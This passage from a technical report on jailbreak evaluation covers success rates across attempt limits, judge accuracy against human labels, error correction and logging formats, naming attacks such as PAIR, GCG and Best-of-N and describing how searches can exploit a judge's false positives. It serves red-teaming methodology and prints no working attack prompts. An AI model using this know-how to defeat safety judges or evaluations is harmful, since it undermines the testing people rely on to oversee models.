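Researchers can report the success rate at several attempt limits instead of one. The resulting curve shows the risk from a single attempt, the risk from a persistent attacker, and the number of attempts at which one attack overtakes another. A researcher who reports only one limit could pick whichever puts a favoured attack ahead, as the reversal at 15 attempts shows.

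A tester doesn't need to run a separate experiment for every limit. Suppose the tester draws *M* answers to each of *n* requests, and *c<sub>i</sub>* of the answers to request *i* succeed. The rate at any limit *K* up to *M* is then estimated by the average chance that *K* answers picked at random from the *M* include a success:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\binom{M-c_i}{K}\Big/\binom{M}{K}\right]$$

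If five of 100 attempts at a request succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 42%. The formula for this estimate comes from tests of whether models can write working code. It suits attacks whose attempts are independent. In attacks like PAIR, later attempts depend on earlier ones, so the formula doesn't suit them and the tester has to record the attempts in order.

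*Depth, Not Breadth* needed 10,000 answers for each combination it tested. Drawing more answers per request does not reduce the uncertainty from having few requests. With 100 requests, a point on the curve at 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues offer a cheaper way to estimate the far end of the curve. They make 100 attempts per request, count the successes, and fit a distribution to the requests' chances of success. From it, they predict how the share of unbroken requests will shrink:

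$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_K \approx (1-\mathrm{ASR}_M)\left(\frac{M}{K}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent *a* depends on how many requests have very small chances of success. If 30% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, about 12% should remain after 1,000, which gives a success rate of 88%. A larger *a* means that the rate climbs faster. (Feng and colleagues state this the wrong way round at one point, but their formulas are consistent with it.)

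Their predictions for 1,000 attempts differed from the measured rates by 1.7 points on average and 6.1 points at most. A simpler method was off by 12.0 points on average. It treated each request's observed success rate as the true rate, so it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. This assumption is often wrong, because a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts but almost no chance of failing all 1,000.

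Feng and colleagues can also predict how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. For text augmentation against Llama 3.1 8B, they predicted that reaching 95% would take 466 attempts, and it took 484. A developer may find the number of attempts easier to use than a success rate, because they can compare it with the number of attempts the service would detect.

Feng and colleagues' distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that this distribution didn't fit its results and added a group of requests that never succeed. But researchers can't tell from 100 attempts whether a request is impossible or has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Predictions far beyond the measured attempts therefore depend on whether researchers assume that some requests never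 succeed, which the data can't settle. Feng and colleagues tested only three attacks on two models, so a measured curve remains better evidence wherever researchers can run enough attempts to measure one.

### Reporting a range of attack settings

Maple and colleagues propose reporting a range of attack settings instead of a range of attempt limits. They want researchers to list every setting they tried, with its success rate, and to add two summary measures. The first, the variant sensitivity measure, is the gap between the best and the mean rate as a share of the best:

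$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best rate} - \text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

A value near zero means the best setting is typical. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best rate was 69% and the mean was 39.7%, which gives 0.42. For bijection learning on the same model, the value was 0.80. The other measure, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. It exceeded the best single setting's success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points across the experiments.

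Maple and colleagues agree that researchers should keep reporting the success rate for the best setting, because attackers will use it. But they argue that the other settings matter too. An attacker can try several on the same request, and a defender who blocks only the best one may miss requests that others can break. Their proposal adds little work, since researchers who report a best setting have usually tested the alternatives already.

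Both measures depend on which settings the researchers include. Fifteen of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded on Mistral-7B, and leaving them out would lower the sensitivity measure from 0.80 to 0.66 without any change in the attack. Adding settings can raise union coverage but never lower it, so two papers' figures are comparable only if the papers tested similar numbers of settings.

Union coverage also mixes the effect of different settings with the effect of extra attempts. Maple and colleagues conclude from their PAIR results that different templates break different requests. But a request gets three chances when a tester tries three templates and only one when the tester uses the best template. Their figures for Mistral-7B allow a rough check:

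| Rounds per template | Best template | At least one of three templates | Expected if each template's successes fell on requests at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |

The last column is 100% minus the product of the three templates' failure rates. The measured coverage is never higher than that, so it can be explained without assuming that the templates work on different requests. Running the best template three times might have achieved the same coverage. That would be the right control, and it would show defenders whether to worry about different templates or repeated attempts.

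The success rate of the best single setting tends to be slightly too high, because researchers pick the setting after seeing the results. If they test 36 settings on 100 requests, the highest rate is probably due partly to chance. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the setting on one group of requests and measuring its success rate on another. HarmBench provides such a split, with 100 requests for tuning and 410 for the final test.

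## Fixing and checking the judge

Even when the attack, the requests and the limits are fixed, the success rate depends on the judge. Fixing the judge means everyone uses the same one, and checking it means comparing its labels with human labels to learn how often it is wrong and whether it overcounts or undercounts successful attacks.

### What counts as a success

When MLCommons prepared attacks for its benchmark, it couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gives the lack of a standard definition of success as one reason. Researchers use at least three criteria, from the loosest to the strictest:

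- no refusal: the model doesn't explicitly decline;
- substantive compliance: the model makes a real attempt to do what the request asks;
- useful harmful content: the answer achieves the request's harmful purpose.

If the magicians' chatbot replies only "Sure, I love that trick!", the reply meets just the first criterion. A full page of instructions that gets the crucial hand movement wrong meets the first two. An answer that would let a reader perform the trick meets all three.

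Phrase matching can test only for refusal, and researchers do this in different ways. *GuidedBench* (2025), a study of why jailbreak evaluations disagree, describes two versions. One counts the attack as a failure if the answer contains any listed refusal phrase. The other counts it as a success if the answer contains any listed phrase that signals compliance. An answer with no phrase from either list is a success under the first version and a failure under the second.

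Even human labels depend on how the labellers define harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its help would work, so malicious code that doesn't run could still count as harmful. They also counted partial answers with heavy caveats as harmful. A judge that correctly rules that useless instructions aren't harmful would be marked wrong against these labels. A judge's accuracy therefore means little unless we know which definition the labellers used.

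MLCommons scores each answer from 0 to 2 on legitimization (whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and on enablement (whether it helps someone carry the behaviour out). In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it is a violation, and so is one that praises the crime without offering practical help. If a paper defines success as useful content, only the first would count.

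### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

StrongREJECT was a response to papers that reported success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues argue that such claims are often substantially exaggerated and blame the lack of a standard, high-quality benchmark. They found that earlier judges greatly overstated success compared with human judgments, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. A judge that checks only for refusal doesn't detect that the answers are worse.

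StrongREJECT asks a language model three questions about each answer. Did the model refuse? How specific was the answer, from 1 to 5? How convincing was it, from 1 to 5? *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out how the three replies combine. The two ratings are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\times\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-1}{4}+\frac{c-1}{4}\right) = (1-r)\times\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

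Here *s* is the specificity rating, *c* is the convincingness rating, and *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings. If the chatbot explains the coin trick in detail and gets 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, its score is 7/8, or 0.875. The story in which the coin vanishes might get 1 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, for a score of 0.125.

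Souly and colleagues chose specificity and convincingness because these two features most consistently had high weights in a regression across several versions of the judge's instructions. They weighted the two equally because the best-fitting weights varied widely with the prompts and jailbreaks in the data, and they wanted the score to work on new attacks.

The judge's instructions tend to raise scores. In the version Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, the judge must give the higher rating when in doubt. Disclaimers don't lower the score except in creative writing. Neither rating requires the judge to check that the instructions in an answer would work, so a detailed, confident but wrong answer can score well.

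The refusal question can cause the opposite error. If the chatbot says "I can't reveal that" and then reveals it, a judge that records a refusal will score the answer zero. MLCommons treats only a clear refusal as final and scores mixed answers on both of its scales.

Naming StrongREJECT doesn't fully specify the judge either:

- Souly and colleagues released both the three-question version and a smaller model trained to produce the score directly.
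- A researcher can report the average score or the share of answers above a cut-off. If ten answers each score 0.6, the average is 0.6, but the success rate is 100% with a cut-off of 0.5 and zero with a cut-off of 0.75.
- *GuidedBench* gives the formula without the rescaling. With the official ratings, an answer that gets the minimum of 1 on both would then score 1 out of 5 instead of zero.
- For models that reason before they answer, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* showed the judge only the final answer, so harmful content in the reasoning couldn't count.

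### Testing judges against people

In 2024, Chao and colleagues chose a judge for JailbreakBench by comparing six on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. They made 200 of the pairs by attacking models with AdvBench requests, and three experts labelled each answer. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority decided the label. The other 100 pairs were harmless examples from XS-Test, a set of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones.

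The published percentages imply that 110 of the 300 answers were real successes and 190 were not, a true success rate of 36.7%. The last column of the table gives the success rate each judge would have reported, calculated from those totals.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Failures wrongly flagged | Successes missed | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74.0% |
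| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20.0% |

Depending on the judge, the reported attack success rate for the same answers could have ranged from 20% to 74%. The judge that agrees most often with people doesn't give the most accurate rate, because failed attacks counted as successes partly offset successful attacks the judge misses. Llama Guard 2 makes nine more mistakes than Llama 3 70B, but its rate is slightly closer to the 36.7% based on human labels.

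Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as the judge because it was about as accurate as GPT-4 and anyone can keep a copy. GPT-4 was expensive, its maker could change it, and it could give different labels to the same answer even with a fixed random seed. The judge's instructions also matter, because Llama 3 70B often refused to act as a judge until Chao and colleagues rewrote them.

The newest comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (a September 2026 preprint by Yujie Mu), tests six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models under five attacks, with three labels per answer. Mu counted partial successes as successes. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, and only 73 are successes. It is harder because it leaves out refusals.

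Most judges of this kind are sets of instructions that can run on any capable language model. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen with its refusal training removed, so that differences between them would come from the instructions. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is itself a trained model.

JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. It splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, did much worse. Mu suggests that breaking the decision into parts helps. These results fit that suggestion, but six judges are too few to establish it.

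Agreement overstates how well the judges identify successes on JailMeter-Eva because most of its answers are failures. A judge that never recorded a success would be right 77.9% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were real successes. Those figures imply that it caught 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged 30 failures.

The order of the best judges is less certain. JADES beat StrongREJECT by 11 answers out of 400 on one set and 7 out of 330 on the other. The team that designed JADES also created JailbreakQR, so the judge and the dataset may define success in the same way. But JADES also won on JailMeter-Eva, which came from the designers of a rival judge. Mu announces a comparison of the judges across families of attack but gives no figures.

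The two studies rank HarmBench's classifier and JailbreakBench's judge in opposite orders. In 2024, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people more often, 90.7% of the time against 78.3%. In 2026, HarmBench's classifier did better on both sets of answers. By then, JailbreakBench's instructions were running on a different language model, which may explain part of the judge's decline. A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the answers used to test it. HarmBench's classifier hadn't changed, but its agreement with people rose from 78.3% to 88.3% on JailbreakQR. Many of its errors in 2024 were on the harmless XS-Test examples.

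### How judge errors change a success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Suppose that a share *α* of the answers really succeed. The judge catches a share TPR of those and wrongly flags a share FPR of the remaining 1 − *α*. With one answer per request, the expected success rate is therefore

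$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$$

In the second form, the reported rate rises from FPR when no attack works to TPR when every attack does. With the error rates from 2024, phrase matching would give a useless attack 64.2% and a perfect one 90.9%, so all real differences between attacks would fall within 27 points. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the range would be 83 points, from 11.6% to 94.5%.

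If the error rates are the same for every model and attack, the judge shrinks the gaps but keeps the order, at least on average. The order can change once the error rates differ, as in the example of two equally unsafe models from Chouldechova and colleagues. The judge, which is 80% accurate on both, has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one model, and 90% and 30% on the other. With a true rate of 50% for each, the formula gives

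$$0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=0.46, \qquad 0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=0.60$$

Testing more requests would make the false 14-point gap look more certain. Judge errors can produce even larger gaps. At a true rate of 50%, a judge with 80% accuracy could give a rate anywhere from 30%, if all its mistakes are missed successes, to 70%, if they are all false alarms.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, compared two judges with human labels on answers from five models. Its GPT judge agreed with the human labels much less on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 than on the others. When *MultiBreak* tried two newer judges on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attack success rates from the two judges differed by about 30%.

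A model's writing style can affect how often judges are wrong about it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which starting an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Language models also tend to favour their own writing, so a judge may treat a target model from its own family differently.

Attacks that use strings of random characters may cause the target model to produce nonsense, which some judges wrongly count as a success. Huang and colleagues found that their judge did this with answers that contained only unknown-word or end-of-text markers. They filtered those answers out, but less obvious nonsense is harder to detect.

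### Correcting the rate

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate from the reported one:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the two models in the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 0.5, so the false gap disappears.

MLCommons has published the figures needed to try this on a real benchmark. Its judge, a group of language models working in stages, labelled 16.4% of violations as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as violations. TPR is therefore 83.6% and FPR is 37.9%. Across all models and attacks, the judge labelled 18.65% of answers as violations. MLCommons doesn't apply the correction itself, but with its figures the result is

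$$\alpha = \frac{0.1865-0.379}{0.836-0.379} = -0.42$$

A success rate of −42% is impossible, so the published error rates can't hold for the benchmark's answers as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers, it would have reported a success rate of at least 37.9% even if every attack had failed, but the most successful category of attack reached only 35.7%. As long as the judge flags violations more often than safe answers, its FPR on the benchmark's attacked answers can't be higher than 18.65%, about half the published figure.

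The likely reason is that the answers MLCommons used to measure the errors differ from those in the benchmark. People labelled 859 answers from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models. The benchmark used 264 requests and eight models, and the labelled set has no examples of two attacks that MLCommons added later. Each request accounts for about 57 of the labelled answers, so a few ambiguous requests could greatly affect the error rates.

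The labelled set may also contain a smaller share of plain refusals than the benchmark, and these are easy to judge. Suppose the judge flags 83.6% of violations, no plain refusals and 37.9% of other safe answers. The benchmark's 18.65% flag rate would then fit a mixture of 10% violations, 63% plain refusals and 27% other safe answers. It would also fit a mixture with no violations, or one with 22% violations and the rest plain refusals. Nobody can work out the true violation rate without knowing how common each kind of answer is.

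The human labels have weaknesses too. Nine people independently labelled the first 40 answers, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. One person labelled the other 819, so any mistakes by that person either count as errors by the judge or hide the judge's real errors. MLCommons also used the labelled set to choose its judge from several candidates, so the published error rates may be slightly too low for answers like those in the set.

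MLCommons argues that grading models relative to a reference model absorbs part of the error they share. Some error remains because the grade is a ratio of two rates. Suppose a model has a true rate of 30% and the reference model has 10%. A judge with a true positive rate of 83.6% and a false positive rate of 15% on both models would report 35.6% and 21.9%, so the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.6. On MLCommons' scale, that changes the grade from "Poor" to "Fair". Subtracting the two rates would cancel the false positive rate's constant contribution, but the measured gap would still be smaller than the true one.

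The same problem appears in JailbreakBench. Llama 3 70B mistook 11.6% of failures for successes in the 2024 comparison, so it should record about 12 false successes if PAIR fails on all 100 requests. But it recorded none for PAIR on Llama 2, and the correction would turn that 0% into −14%. Llama 2's answers to PAIR were probably much easier to judge than the examples in the comparison. At least 160 of the 200 attacked examples there used prompts found on Vicuna, which refuses far less often than Llama 2, and another 100 were deliberately confusing examples from XS-Test.

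Even when the error rates are right, correcting a success rate makes it less precise, because the correction divides the margin of error by TPR − FPR. The margin more than doubles for the MLCommons judge and nearly quadruples for phrase matching. With phrase matching, the margin for a success rate near 50% on 100 requests would grow from about 10 points to about 37. Uncertainty in the error rates widens it further.

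*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes. People need to label only the flagged answers, which saves much work when most attacks fail. But the method can't restore successes that the judge missed, because it recovers only TPR × *α*. In the example of the two equally unsafe models, it would give 38% and 45% instead of 50% for both, reducing the false gap from 14 points to 7.

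Precision also has to be measured on the same models and attacks as the rate. The trained version of StrongREJECT had a precision of only 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, while the three-question version was one of the best judges in Mu's tests. The two versions are different judges, but the answers they judged also differed greatly. Those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* included answers from attacks with up to 10,000 attempts per request, which give a judge many chances to be wrong.

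### Errors over many attempts

When one flagged answer is enough to count a request as broken, each further attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a failure. If none of *K* answers is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, false successes follow the same formula as real ones, with FPR as the chance per attempt:

$$P(\text{false success within }K) = 1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^K$$

| False positive rate per answer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
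|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5.8% (JADES on JailbreakQR) | 5.8% | 45.0% | 99.7% |
| 11.6% (Llama 3 70B in 2024) | 11.6% | 70.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 attempts, even the best judge in Mu's study could make a perfectly safe model look completely unprotected. The real effect is usually smaller because errors tend to cluster on certain requests. If a judge always misclassifies answers to the same few requests and never the rest, extra attempts add no false successes. There are also few chances for error when a model gives the same plain refusal 100 times.

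Attacks that search for an answer the judge will flag as harmful make the problem worse. Best-of-N does this unintentionally by producing thousands of answers until the judge flags one. GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG, does it more directly by using a judge's scores to guide its search. The search may lead to harmful answers or merely to answers that the judge wrongly flags, and the judge's scores don't distinguish between the two. JailbreakBench therefore bars attacks from using its judge.

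*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, and all 100 attempts at a request fail. The chance of at least one false success is 63%, but the chance of three or more is only 8%. Requiring three would mean that a request with a single real success in 100 attempts no longer counts as broken, even though one success may be all an attacker needs. Having a person read the flagged answers avoids that trade-off, at least for a small test.

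### What a fixed judge secures

To fix a judge, researchers must specify its model, its instructions, its cut-off and the part of the answer it grades. Two teams that use the same specification apply the same rule, so neither can get a higher rate by choosing a more lenient definition of success. Anyone with the saved answers can also check the labels. But the same judge may still make more errors on one model or attack than on another.

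One response is to keep only requests that are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does this with ReliableBench, a subset of HarmBench. This should reduce judges' errors, but it also changes which harms the success rate covers. For example, subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence, so a test built this way may provide little evidence about it.

The other response is to measure the errors separately for each model and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, but this takes a lot of labelling. To estimate a false positive rate of about 10% to within 5 points, people have to label about 140 failed answers, so covering every combination of eight models and eleven attacks would take more than 12,000. MLCommons' 859 labels, spread evenly over 12 models and 10 attacks, would come to about seven per combination.

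Researchers with a smaller budget can check the judge only on the comparison they want to make. If a paper claims that one attack beats another by 10 points on a particular model, people can label a random sample of the model's answers to both attacks, including some that the judge didn't flag. A few hundred labels may be enough to show whether the judge's error rate differs between the two attacks.

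## Standard formats for result records

Papers on jailbreaks often report only the final attack success rate, but checking a judge's labels requires the answers the judge read. A result record is a structured file that describes how a researcher produced a result and contains the individual outcomes behind it. Each fact has its own named field, so software can read thousands of records without anyone copying numbers out of papers.

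Suppose a tester attacks the magicians' chatbot and publishes a record. A second tester could use it to rerun the attack on the chatbot's next version with the same settings. A critic could recompute the success rate under another rule, such as a stricter judge or a lower attempt limit, without running the attack again. Someone else could pool the record with other testers' results to find which tricks every chatbot reveals.

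### Summary rows, configurations and item-level logs

Different uses of a result record need different amounts of detail. A summary row holds only the headline result, such as a fiction attack succeeding on 80% of requests. A run configuration lists the settings needed to repeat the test. An item-level log holds every request, attempt, answer and label, which a critic needs to recompute the success rate.

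Software can calculate a summary row from an item-level log, but not the other way round. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore saves all three levels together. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* explains how to turn Inspect logs into tables with one row per run, sample, message or event.

### A worked record

In an invented test, a tester sends five requests to the magicians' chatbot. The attack wraps each request in four different stories, and a judge labels all 20 answers. In this grid, 1 is a success and 0 is a failure:

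| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin-03 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| card-11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rope-02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cup-07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ring-05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The attack success rate is 80%, because four of the five requests had at least one success. Of the 20 individual answers, 7 (35%) succeeded. If the tester had allowed only two attempts per request, picked at random from the four, the expected rate would have been 50%. A reader can work out the 35% and the 50% from the grid, but not from a summary row that gives only the 80%.

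The grid still needs a configuration. The next table lists every field in the complete record and, for each one, a comparison that becomes impossible if only that field is missing.

| Field | Entry | Comparison lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and version | Story wrapper 1.2, with its helper model and settings | This attack against its own earlier version |
| Dataset and items | TrickBench 2.1, with the five request labels | This attack against another, request by request |
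| Prompt limit (*n*) | 5 | This rate against another, with a margin of error |
| Attempt limit (*K*) | 4, with no early stopping | This attack against one that had ten attempts |
| Token limit | 512, which no answer reached | This run against one that cut answers short |
| Target version and settings | Chatbot of 1 September, system prompt 7, temperature 0.7 | The chatbot before and after an update |
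| Judge and version | TrickJudge 3, with its instructions and cut-off | This rate against one from an older version of the judge |
| Every attempt | 20 prompts and 20 answers | The same answers under a new judge |
| Every label | 20 labels | The original judge's verdicts against a person's, answer by answer |

The fields *n* and *K* are redundant only if the grid is complete, since a reader could then find them by counting its rows and columns. Suppose two of the failures were really crashes, in which the chatbot never answered. The rate per answer is 35% if the tester counts crashes as failures and 39% if the tester leaves them out. The stated *n* and *K* show how many answers there should have been, so a reader can notice that two are missing.

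Early stopping causes a similar problem. If the attack had stopped at the first success on each request, the tester would have recorded four successes in 14 answers. The rate per answer would have fallen from 35% to 29% because card-11, the easiest request, would have contributed one success instead of four.

### What jailbreak projects save

JailbreakBench publishes an artefact for each base prompt. Chao and colleagues print one from PAIR's attack on Vicuna, for a request to write a phishing email. It has these fields:

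- the base prompt (which they call the goal), with its position in the list, a short label and its harm category;
- the attack prompt and the model's response;
- the number of queries the attack made, which was 30, and the number it needed for a jailbreak, which was 5;
- the number of tokens in the prompts, 3,564, and in the responses, 3,729;
- the judge's label, which is "true".

Separate metadata covers the attack's settings and overall success rate. The two query counts let a reader estimate how the success rate would change under a lower attempt limit. The token counts are probably totals for all 30 queries, since they average about 120 per query in each direction.

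The JailbreakBench artefact contains only one prompt and one response, so 29 of the 30 exchanges are missing. Critics can relabel the saved response with a stricter judge, but if that judge rejects it, they can't tell whether one of the other 29 would have passed, so the recomputed success rate may be too low. The artefact also has no field for the judge. Readers can look up the judge while the artefact stays in JailbreakBench, which uses one judge for everyone, but a label copied into another database would lose that information.

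For each run, Fang and colleagues' Jailbreak Foundry saves the configuration, the cost and a trace of every sample. Readers can use the cost file to compare attacks with similar costs, which they can't do from success rates alone. The configuration matters for reproducing results. Some papers omitted sampling settings, retry rules or details of how the software formatted messages, so Fang and colleagues treat the differences between published and reproduced success rates as estimates.

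### The Inspect log format

General evaluation formats can hold jailbreak results too. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, an Inspect log contains the task and its version, the dataset's name, location and sample identifiers, the model's settings, and any limits on tokens, time or cost. It also lists software package versions and the revision of the tester's code. A separate flag shows whether the tester had changed the code without saving the changes as a new revision. If so, the revision number doesn't identify the program that ran.

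For each sample, the log records the input, conversation, output, scores, tokens used and any errors. It also records whether a fallback model answered instead of the target, because such an answer isn't evidence about the target.

In Inspect, a repeat of the whole dataset is called an "epoch". The total number of samples is the number of dataset items multiplied by the number of epochs, so a reader could mistake it for *n*. If the tester ran the invented test as four epochs, the log would report 20 total samples, although *n* is 5. Another field gives the rule for combining the repeats into one score.

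The format has no field specifically for a jailbreak attack. One tester might record the attack as a "solver", Inspect's term for a step that produces the model's answer, while another might put it in the free-form metadata. Both logs would be valid, but software couldn't reliably match them by attack. Jailbreak researchers would have to agree on where to put the attack's name and version.

Inspect also helps people check a judge's scores. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes how a reviewer can correct a score by hand while the log records the change. Inspect can then recalculate the overall rate.

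### A shared format for all evaluations

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common format for evaluation results from any source, along with a public database and programs that convert existing logs, including Inspect's. The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who want to improve the reporting of AI evaluations. The paper gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because the testers used different harnesses.

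A record in this format consists of a summary file and an optional item-level file. The summary file must identify the run, the source of the result, the evaluation software and the model, and must include the scores and when the record was created. The test date and generation settings are optional. If an Inspect log includes the judge model's name and instructions, the converter copies them into the record.

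Batzner and colleagues kept the list of required fields short so that the database could include older results, which often lack details. A valid record may therefore have too little information for most of the comparisons in the worked example. Every record names the model, but averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% give the temperature, 23% the maximum number of tokens, and 30% the sample size behind the uncertainty estimate. These figures describe evaluations in general. None of the 25 most common benchmarks in the database is a jailbreak test, so jailbreak papers may report these details more or less often.

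Item-level files can show why two runs disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one test, the two runs used the same recipe but had no items in common, because a change in row order had made the software select different examples. On another, the official answers from the Pythia models were blank and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored slightly higher. The averages alone would have shown only that the scores differed. Batzner and colleagues caution that even item-level records can't always identify the cause if details of how the model was run are missing.

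The EvalEval Coalition advises model developers to disclose decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, the harness and its version, how the system handled context, the test set, and the number of attempts. That list is for evaluations in general and doesn't include attacks or judges, so a jailbreak tester has to add both.

### Why keep every answer

Chouldechova and colleagues write that errors in defining or measuring a success rate are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs, so they had to run new experiments to study Generation Exploitation.

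Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers per request, or 39,200 for a set of 100 requests, but their judge labeled only 100 of them. Even a complete log of its labels would have left out the other 39,100 answers. If the log had included every answer, anyone could have run the judge on the rest.

Chouldechova and colleagues instead had to generate about 240,000 new answers per model. The older answers could have shown whether the single-answer rate varied between the original settings, but they couldn't have replaced all the new ones. Eight answers per setting are too few to measure the best of 49, and Chouldechova and colleagues also tested higher temperatures.

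The example suggests that researchers who can't save everything should prioritize answers over labels, because the answers are needed both to check the existing labels and to relabel with a new judge.

Item-level data is also useful across studies. OpenEval, a public repository, uses individual test items as its basic entries and stores responses and statistics with each one. If jailbreak researchers did the same, maintainers could easily find the requests that every model answers without any attack.

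### Cost, privacy and hazardous content

UK AISI says that detailed Inspect logs can reach several gigabytes. Logs of AI agents grow especially fast because each call to the model repeats the conversation so far. UK AISI made typical agent logs about ten times smaller by storing repeated messages only once and compressing the files. Readers who need only the settings and overall scores can load those without the rest.

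Jailbreak logs are usually much smaller. At 512 tokens per answer and about four characters per token, 39,200 answers take up roughly 80 megabytes as plain text. Regenerating answers is likely to cost far more than storing them. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Privacy is a smaller problem for most jailbreak benchmarks than for other tests, because researchers wrote the requests. It becomes serious if the requests come from real users. Logs can also record passwords or other details of the tester's systems. Inspect, for instance, never saves the web addresses it uses to send notifications, since these may contain secrets. A tester can protect users by publishing request identifiers and labels without the text, although an identifier such as "coin-03" is safer than one that includes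 a username.

The hardest objection to answer about publishing complete logs is that the log of a successful attack contains a working prompt and a harmful response. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hesitated to publish such prompts, but argue that developers can use them to train models to resist attacks.

A tester can withhold the prompts and answers and still publish a useful record. With only the identifiers, categories and labels, readers can recalculate the success rate with a lower attempt limit or different weights for the harm categories, and compare two attacks request by request. They can't apply a new judge, but the tester could run one and publish the new labels, or give selected researchers access to the answers.

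Readers would then have to trust that the tester hadn't altered the hidden log. Every Eval Ever already includes a partial solution, a checksum for the item-level file. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A tester could publish the checksum with the summary, and an auditor who later received the log could confirm that it was the original. The project's validation software would need to accept records whose log is withheld, because it currently checks that every file mentioned in a record is present.

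### The GPT-6 Astra system card

Developers often publish jailbreak results in a system card, a document about a model's safety tests that is released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests, one with a fixed set of attack prompts and one with automated attackers that adjust their approach over several messages. The table compares the card's jailbreak section with the fields of the worked record.

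| Field | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and version | Attacker models "such as GPT-Red", without versions | Attackers from internal red-teaming, without names or versions |
| Dataset and items | Three areas of risk, but no dataset name or identifiers | Absent |
| Prompt limit (*n*) | Absent | Absent |
| Attempt limit (*K*) | Apparently one answer per prompt | Results for a range of limits |
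| Token limit | Absent | Absent |
| Target version and settings | Main model without production safeguards, but no generation settings | The same |
| Judge and version | Success means unsafe assistance, but no judge named | Success means meaningful help with harm, but no judge or cut-off |
| Every attempt and label | Absent | Absent |

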